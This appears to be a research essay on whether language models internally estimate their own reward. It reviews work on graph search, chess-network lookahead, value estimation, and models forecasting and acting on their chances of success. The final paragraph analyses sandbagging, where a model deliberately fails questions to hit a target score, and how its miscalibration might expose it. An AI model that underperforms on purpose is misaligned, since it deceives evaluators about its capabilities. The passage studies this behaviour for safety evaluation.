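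The number of layers doesn't seem to cause the ceiling. The small transformer had eight layers, and giving it 16 or 32 didn't help. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a transformer with k layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps in a graph, which is 33 steps for eight layers. Each added layer can roughly double the distance because it can join two known stretches of a path. The comparison is approximate because that construction lets every position attend to every other, unlike an ordinary language model. But Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead when their training mixed easy and hard graphs.

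The uneven results also suggest a problem with training. At depth five, Qwen 3 32B solved at least 99% of the graphs with four or five branches but did no better than chance on the smaller graphs with two or three. The larger models were also trained on few examples, 2,000 for the 32B models and 100 for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the ceiling but doubt it would be enough.

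### Does the ceiling apply to reward estimates?

A model that can't learn to trace six connections when trained only on final answers probably doesn't simulate a long solution, such as a 20-step derivation, while reading the prompt, unless something in its training taught it to.

Estimating reward doesn't require tracing a path, even on star graphs. With ten branches and examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved all 100 test graphs at depth four (40 connections), 83 at depth five (50 connections) and 42 at depth six (60 connections). A predictor could therefore estimate the chance of success by counting connections.

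If the three depths were equally common, the average success rate would be 75%. The variance in single outcomes would be 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, and a predictor given only the depth would explain 32% of it. Most of the remaining variance depends on which graphs the model gets wrong. Node numbers and branches are random, so there may be few clues to which graphs those are, apart from the path itself and the order in which the prompt lists the connections.

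The two tasks also differ in how easy they are to learn. On a star graph, a model that traces two of five connections does no better than one that guesses, so training does not reinforce a partial strategy. A reward estimate improves with partial information, such as the topic or a rough forecast of the number of steps, so training can improve it gradually. Training on real prompts would also mix easy and hard problems, as did the graphs that led to deeper planning. The ceiling may still apply to any part of the reward that depends on a long exact calculation, since a partial calculation might not improve the estimate.

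### Judging a chess position in one pass

Chess is a good test of how accurate a single-pass estimate can become when a model is trained directly to make it. Chess programs normally search through many possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the results of such a search without carrying it out. The training data were 15.3 billion estimates from Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, which spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games. The largest transformer had 270 million parameters and 16 layers.

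The model estimates the value of one chess move per forward pass, and a program then plays the move with the highest value. It reached a grandmaster-level Elo rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from positions in its training data, so memorised positions can't explain the result.

Search still gives better play. The table shows Elo ratings from a tournament between the programs. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to scoring about 91% of the available game points.

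| Program | Value network without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

So a single pass can replace much, but not all, of the search. We can't tell from the ratings how the networks do this, but they could be relying partly on recognizing types of position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that correctly evaluates a fortress as a draw. A fortress is a defensive position that the opponent can't break through, however long the game continues. A network could learn what fortresses look like, whereas proving the draw by calculation would mean ruling out every attempt to break through.

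### Lookahead inside a chess network

At least one chess network also looks ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that chooses moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again, called the third move.

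Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in layer 10 at the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, replacing the activations at the most influential one reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's, and a probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

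The puzzles favoured positions where lookahead was likely, so these figures don't measure how often the network uses it in general. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The signal for the seventh was weak, and the results varied with the type of position. The network also represented alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other.

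In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) likewise found largely separate pathways for different candidate moves in a newer version of Leela. But even very short lookahead didn't always determine the choice. In one position where a queen move was immediate checkmate, the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%.

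*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the correct move but its final output did not. The network still showed signs of lookahead in these puzzles. When the researchers steered it away from its preference for safe play, it chose the correct move in 71.7% of them.

Leela also has a value head, which shares its layers with the move-choosing part and predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of the same puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. This comparison includes one step of lookahead outside the network, because the value head rated the positions after the moves had been made. The value head could use the same information about future moves, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it does, because they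 measured the effects of their interventions only on the choice of move.

### What carries over from chess to language

Leela's value head closely resembles a predictor of V(x). It learns from the results of games that Leela plays against itself, so it estimates an average outcome over the ways play might continue. Its success supports the idea that a network can estimate such an average without working through every continuation. The work on lookahead also shows that a transformer can learn to represent several dependent moves in one pass without being taught how.

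But chess networks get far more training for this task than language models do. Ruoss and colleagues' model learned from billions of values, and the part of Leela that chooses moves learns to reproduce the results of a search. In its initial training, a language model learns only to predict the next token. Critics in reinforcement learning learn to predict reward, but from far fewer prompts, and they were poor at judging individual steps.

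Future chess moves are also easier to represent than future sentences. The board has 64 squares, the rules never change, and Leela can store information about a future move on the square where the piece will land. A language model has no position for a sentence it hasn't written. Leela's lookahead also faded at about the seventh move, counting both players' moves, while a written proof may have dozens of dependent steps. Chess is therefore stronger evidence that a model could estimate reward through recognition and limited lookahead than that it could simulate a whole response.

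### Writing out the lookahead

A model can go beyond the depth of one pass if it writes down what it expects to happen before giving an estimate. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this with a method called self-taught lookahead. One of their tasks was WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The method works as follows:

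1. From a page s, the agent tries several possible actions, and the value model rates each of the resulting pages.
2. The highest rating, multiplied by a discount factor γ, becomes the new target for page s.
3. Mendes and Ritter put together a short text that names the best action, describes the page it leads to and gives the value model's reasons for its rating.
4. They fine-tune the value model to write this text and then the target value.

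In symbols, the target is

y(s) = γ × max over a of V(s′), where s′ is the page that action a leads to

After training, the value model predicts the next action and page itself, so it can rate a page without trying out the actions. The method uses no real rewards. About 1,500 examples from 50 shopping tasks were enough to raise the agent's success rate on 500 new tasks from 26.4% to 36.6%, with GPT-3.5 proposing the actions. Using GPT-4o to rate the pages gave 40.6%.

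To see which part of the text mattered, Mendes and Ritter trained versions with less of it.

| Training text | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.4 | 30% |
| Value only | 70.9 | 34% |
| Value, next action and page | 74.4 | 32% |
| Value, next action and page, and reasons | 76.4 | 42% |

The full text worked best, but the success rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of 50 tasks. If so, the difference between 34% and 42% is only four tasks. A longer text also gives the model more forward passes as well as more information to learn from, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

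On the shopping site, the model could usefully write out only one step of lookahead. Further rounds of training didn't help, because it was poor at predicting more than one page ahead. But it could simulate several steps in the Game of 24, a number puzzle in which each step combines two numbers into one.

This method's target also differs from V(x), because it assumes the agent takes the best action. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) instead averages over the policy's own choices, as V(x) does. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.62, while the best action alone gives 0.9. A forecast based on the best action would be too high for a policy that often picks one of the others.

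Written lookahead removes the limit on depth, but the estimate no longer comes from one reading of the prompt. Sampling the lookahead at random can also make the estimate vary between attempts. It may still be useful, since 50 tokens of lookahead before a 2,000-token response add only 2.5% to the text the model writes. If a problem's outcome depends on every step, though, the lookahead might have to be about as long as the solution, and the model could then write the solution and have it scored instead.

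## Whether the model has reason to hold the estimate, can state it and acts on it

A model could estimate its reward from a few features of the prompt, but training may not have pushed it to learn how. A critic's loss measures how well it predicts reward, whereas training a policy only raises or lowers the probabilities of responses, and the general level of reward for a prompt cancels out of the calculation.

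### Why the level of reward drops out

Developers usually train a policy to maximise average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give the best possible policy for this objective as

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)) / Σ π_ref(y′ | x) × e^(r(x, y′))

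where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. Adding C(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(C(x)), so the best policy stays the same. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy then picks the better one 73% of the time. It does exactly the same when the rewards are 101 and 100, although the expected reward is 100 points higher.

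The individual training updates have the same property. On average, a basic policy-gradient update moves the weights by

Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x)

where ∇log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that most increases the log-probability of response y. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the rewards, such as a critic's estimate for the prompt, changes this average by

−b(x) × Σ π(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x) = −b(x) × ∇Σ π(y | x) = −b(x) × ∇1 = 0

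because the probabilities always add up to one.

For example, suppose a softmax over two scores gives response A a probability of 0.7 and response B a probability of 0.3. A small increase in A's score raises A's log-probability by about 0.3 times that increase and lowers B's by about 0.7 times it. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the average gradient for A's score is 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.21. If they are 101 and 100, it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 101 − 0.3 × 0.7 × 100, which is also 0.21. Adding a large constant to both rewards makes single updates noisier but doesn't change the average update.

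### Token probabilities as changes in value

A related formula links the probability of each token to its value. Suppose a policy maximises its reward plus τ times its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. The best policy then satisfies

log π\*(a | s) = (Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / τ

Here s is the text so far, a is a possible next token, Q\*(s, a) is the value of choosing that token, and V\*(s) is the value of the text before the choice. These are "soft" values, which count entropy as well as reward, so V\*(x) is somewhat higher than the expected reward V(x).

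Suppose τ is 1 and the policy has only two possible responses, each one token long, with rewards of 2 and 1. Then V\* is log(e² + e¹), or about 2.31, and the responses have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. V\* is the sum of the expected reward, 1.73, and the entropy, 0.58. If the rewards are 102 and 101 instead, V\* rises to 102.31 and the probabilities don't change.

When the reward comes only at the end, Q\*(s, a) is simply the value of the text after adding the token. The log-probability of each token is then the change in value that it causes, divided by τ. Adding up these changes over a whole response gives

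τ × log π\*(y | x) = r(x, y) − V\*(x)

The probabilities of two responses are enough to calculate the difference between their rewards, because V\*(x) cancels. Calculating V\*(x) itself also requires knowing at least one of the rewards.

Xu and colleagues use this formula to motivate their search for "value neurons". They reason that a capable policy may implicitly encode information about value, but they don't present this as a proof. The formula is compatible with their idea, but a network could also produce the right probabilities by representing only differences in value.

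In the exact mapping that Blondel and colleagues derive, with τ = 1, V\*(x) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores that a language model feeds into softmax at the end of the prompt. The training loss doesn't force this value to match the reward, because adding the same number to all the scores changes the value but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Implicit rewards

A model tuned on preferences also defines a reward of its own. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* examines this implicit reward, which is

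β × ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where β is a fixed scaling factor. The reward of a response is high if tuning made it much more likely. Developers can put this formula into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. As with any Bradley–Terry reward, the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses.

Computing the implicit reward also requires a finished response. Averaging it over the model's own responses gives β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π_ref, which measures how much tuning has changed the model on that prompt. If tuning changed nothing on a prompt, the average is zero, however good or bad the model's answers are.

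An experiment in the same paper shows that a model can judge responses almost perfectly and still be unable to produce correct ones. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on descriptions of graphs. For each graph, the preferred response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every node once and returns to the start, and the rejected response was another ordering of the nodes. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time. But the model never wrote a correct route itself, even for the training graphs.

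The paper explains this with a theorem. Suppose a model's implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ. Training may do this while multiplying the total probability of correct responses by no more than e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 2 and the starting model is right once in a billion attempts, the tuned model may be right only about seven times in a billion. Its expected reward is then close to zero, and its skill at comparing given responses doesn't help anyone predict this from the prompt.

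### Reasons to hold an estimate anyway

These arguments show that a policy can be optimal without representing V(x), but real policies might still develop an estimate of it for several reasons.

To choose well between two tokens, a model needs some information about what is likely to follow each. In Blondel and colleagues' mapping, a token's score is its immediate reward plus the soft value of everything that could follow, which the network has to compute from the earlier text alone. They prove that next-token training reaches its lowest loss when the scores include this future value, provided the network can represent any function and training finds the optimum. In tests with tiny models, where they could calculate the sums over possible sequences exactly, next-token training reached the same loss as training a model that scores whole sequences.

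The guarantee is much weaker for a realistic network. Blondel and colleagues show that the divergence from the ideal distribution is at most 2T times the largest error in any token's score, where T is the maximum length of a response. If T is 500 and the largest error is 0.01, the limit is 10, which would allow a distribution very different from the ideal one. The theory shows that next-token training is compatible with lookahead, but the failures on path-finding tasks suggest that training often doesn't produce it.

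To choose perfectly between tokens, a model needs only the differences between their values. If a model always fails on one prompt and always succeeds on another, no token affects the outcome on either, so a model that represented only these differences couldn't tell the two prompts apart. A model might instead compute the value of each likely continuation, and averaging those values would give V(x), but whether language models do this is conjecture.

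The option to decline gives the model a more direct reason to estimate its reward. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it is better than declining only when p is above one half. Adding 100 to all three scores still doesn't change the best policy, but because the score for declining is fixed, the difference between the two options depends on p. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, the model should always guess and doesn't need to estimate p.

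An estimate of success could similarly help a model decide when to reason for longer. Suppose success earns 1 point and extra reasoning subtracts 0.1. The extra reasoning is worthwhile on a problem where it raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, but not on one where the chance rises only from 0.95 to 0.97. Xu and colleagues suggest that such estimates are useful throughout a solution because they indicate whether the current approach is likely to work. This is plausible, but they don't test whether this usefulness explains why value information appears in activations.

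A model could also learn about difficulty before any reinforcement learning. Textbooks mark their harder exercises, and forum users say which problems they couldn't solve. Predicting this text is easier for a model that represents how hard a problem is. Text written by people would teach a model what people find hard, which only partly overlaps with what is hard for the model. This explanation fits Lugoloobi and colleagues' finding that activations encode how hard a problem is for people more accurately than the model's own success, but none of the studies discussed here has tested it.

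### Predicting their own responses

A model that holds an estimate may still be unable to report it. Dong and colleagues compared models' stated estimates of their response lengths with estimates that probes made from the activations. They asked chat models to estimate the length in tokens before answering a question, and compared the estimates with the lengths of the models' earlier responses to the same questions. For base models, the prompt included a few examples with the correct lengths, and the rank correlations were near zero. Most chat models did only slightly better, while the probes did much better.

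Dong and colleagues conclude that the activations contain more information about the response than the models can access explicitly. Inexperience with counting in tokens wouldn't explain the low rank correlations, because a model that used the wrong unit could still put the lengths in the right order. But the comparison favours the probes, because they had learned from many examples of the correct answer. Asking a model to estimate the length may also change its response, so it could keep to its estimate and still be wrong about the length of its earlier response.

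*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) reports similar difficulties with other properties. Even the most capable models it covers struggled to predict whether they would refuse a request, which words they would associate with each other, and how hard they would find a question. When asked to write questions they could not answer, nearly all of them wrote factual questions they could clearly answer. None asked for something like the exact time it had written the question. This failure may reflect a lack of inventiveness as much as a lack of self-knowledge.

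### Predicting their own success

Predicting success is closer to predicting reward than predicting length is, and such predictions can be judged on calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated percentages are right on average, so that it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination, which AUROC measures, is how reliably the model gives higher percentages to tasks it will solve than to tasks it will fail. A model that says 95% for every task it solves and 90% for every task it fails has perfect discrimination but is badly overconfident.

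In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer to a question, without seeing any proposed answer. The models did this well, and the ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, though they were poorly calibrated there. Training can therefore connect a model's knowledge of the question to a forecast, but this result doesn't show whether the model would have forecast well without it. The models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested had no such training, and their stated confidence predicted success on trivia much less well than the activation probes did.

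*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested forecasts by Llama, GPT and Claude models on tasks that need answers longer than one word, using 1,140 Python programming tasks from BigCodeBench. Each model read a task and stated its chance of solving it in a single attempt, which for a pass/fail reward is V(x). In a separate run, it wrote the code. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a serious mistake. Reasoning models had to forecast without hidden reasoning, because otherwise they could have solved the task first.

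All the models were overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance. Larger and newer models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude models improved on both measures as their general capability increased, but most of them still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for more recent ones.

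Models with poor discrimination aren't necessarily worse than people at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which language models were typically at least as good as humans at predicting how well they would do at answering trivia questions and interpreting drawings. They also cite Binder and colleagues, who tested whether models can predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations, rather than whether they would succeed.

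Barkan and colleagues tested whether models forecast their own success better as they gain information. They had ten models work on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, each of which requires fixing a fault in an existing program. A model could run up to 70 commands per problem, and after each one it stated its chance of eventually succeeding.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling the problems they solved from the ones they failed after submitting their solutions than after their first command. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on the problems they would solve, which raised their AUROC at first. They then slowly gained confidence on the problems they would fail, and their AUROC dropped below its initial level. Models that reasoned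 before answering did no better than the others.

The true expected reward doesn't rise or fall on average as the model writes its response, so a model whose first estimates are too high should lower them as it learns more. A model that grows more confident during an attempt that will fail may be responding to how much work it has done or how reasonable its code looks.

All these tasks have checkable results. Researchers could also ask a chat model to predict the score a person or a reward model will give its next response, and compare the prediction with the average score of several responses. None of the studies described here does this. A fair test would have to tell the model something about the rater's scale, because it could not guess a reward model's arbitrary constants. A second model would also have to make the same predictions, to show whether the first has any special knowledge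 of its own responses.

### Deciding whether to attempt a task

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their forecasts. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve programming tasks. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It also saw the results of the contracts it had accepted earlier.

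Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could, and arranged them in all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would accept half and earn an average of $0.50 per contract. This choice of tasks makes the results clear but limits what they show about self-knowledge, because the same tasks were easy or hard for all the models. A model needed only to recognise how hard a task was, without knowing anything specific to itself.

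Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about zero. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had not got better at telling which tasks it would solve. It had become more selective, which is enough to raise profits if a model can already tell this better than chance. For example, a model that accepts only the half of the contracts it rates most likely to succeed, and solves 65% of them, earns an average of 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per contract offered.

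The accept and decline decisions closely followed the stated percentages. Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold above which a model accepts, allowing it to vary with the model's profit so far, and found that nearly all the decisions fitted one. At the threshold, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where p is the threshold, w is the current profit and u(w) is how much the model values that profit. Suppose the threshold is 80% at a profit of zero. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one. By this measure, every model avoided risk, and Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions are approximately rational given the models' overconfident forecasts.

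A high threshold may also arise if the model has learned to discount its own percentages. If it solves only half of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance, then 80% is the right threshold for a risk-neutral model. The method can't distinguish this discounting from risk aversion because it assumes that the model uses its stated percentages without adjustment when it decides.

The decisions may also match the forecasts simply because the model had to write its percentage immediately before its decision, in the same reply, so it could read the number from the text and apply a threshold. The agreement shows that the stated number can guide the decision, but not that both come from an internal estimate. The prompt also told the models that past failures were a sign of overconfidence, which may have led some of them to decline more often.

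### Acting on something the model doesn't state

An experiment can avoid this problem by collecting decisions and stated confidence separately. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or hands it over. The researchers compared these decisions with the entropy of the model's answers to the same questions asked normally. Entropy is high when the model divides its probability between several answers. They also controlled for surface cues that suggest how hard a question is.

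In most cases, this entropy was more closely related to the models' decisions than to their stated confidence. A model's behaviour can therefore reflect its uncertainty better than its words do. When the researchers changed the game so that the model could pass on a question instead of delegating it, its choices were more closely related to the questions' objective difficulty, with an AUROC 0.07 higher. The way researchers present the choice may therefore affect whether a model relies on its own uncertainty or on general signs of difficulty.

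*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report that extends earlier positive findings, also concludes that recent models can base decisions on confidence in their own knowledge. The results depended on whether the questions tested facts or reasoning and whether they were multiple choice. The report attributes part of this variation to each model's general tendency to answer or decline. As in the contract experiment, a model with useful information about its success can still perform badly if it uses the wrong threshold.

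Uncertainty about a short answer is much easier to detect than the expected reward of a long response. If the answer is a single letter, the next-token probabilities show how uncertain the model is. At the start of an essay, the same spread of probabilities may show only that the model could open with "The" or "In", which has little effect on the score. Evidence that models act on uncertainty about short answers therefore doesn't show that they act on an estimate of V(x) for long responses.

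The evidence on effort is less favourable. The length of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning followed how difficult humans find the problems rather than the model's own success rate. It could therefore depend on a representation of general difficulty, which might be a sensible guide to effort but isn't an estimate of the model's reward.

Changing the activations would give more direct evidence that the model uses the estimate. The experiments on "value neurons" are inconclusive because those neurons may have other functions. A better test would change the estimate without changing the model's ability to solve the tasks. If researchers shifted the activations in the direction that a probe associates with failure, a model that uses the estimate should decline more tasks or reason for longer. If they then required it to attempt every task, it should still solve as many as before.

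A model that hides its abilities would also need to predict its own success. Suppose it aims for 50 on a 100-question test and estimates that it can solve every question. It attempts 50 and deliberately fails the rest. If it solves only 60% of those 50, it scores 30. Barkan and colleagues expect that the overconfidence they measured would make such models miss their targets by a wide margin, which evaluators could probably detect. They also warn that calibration could improve quickly in future models.
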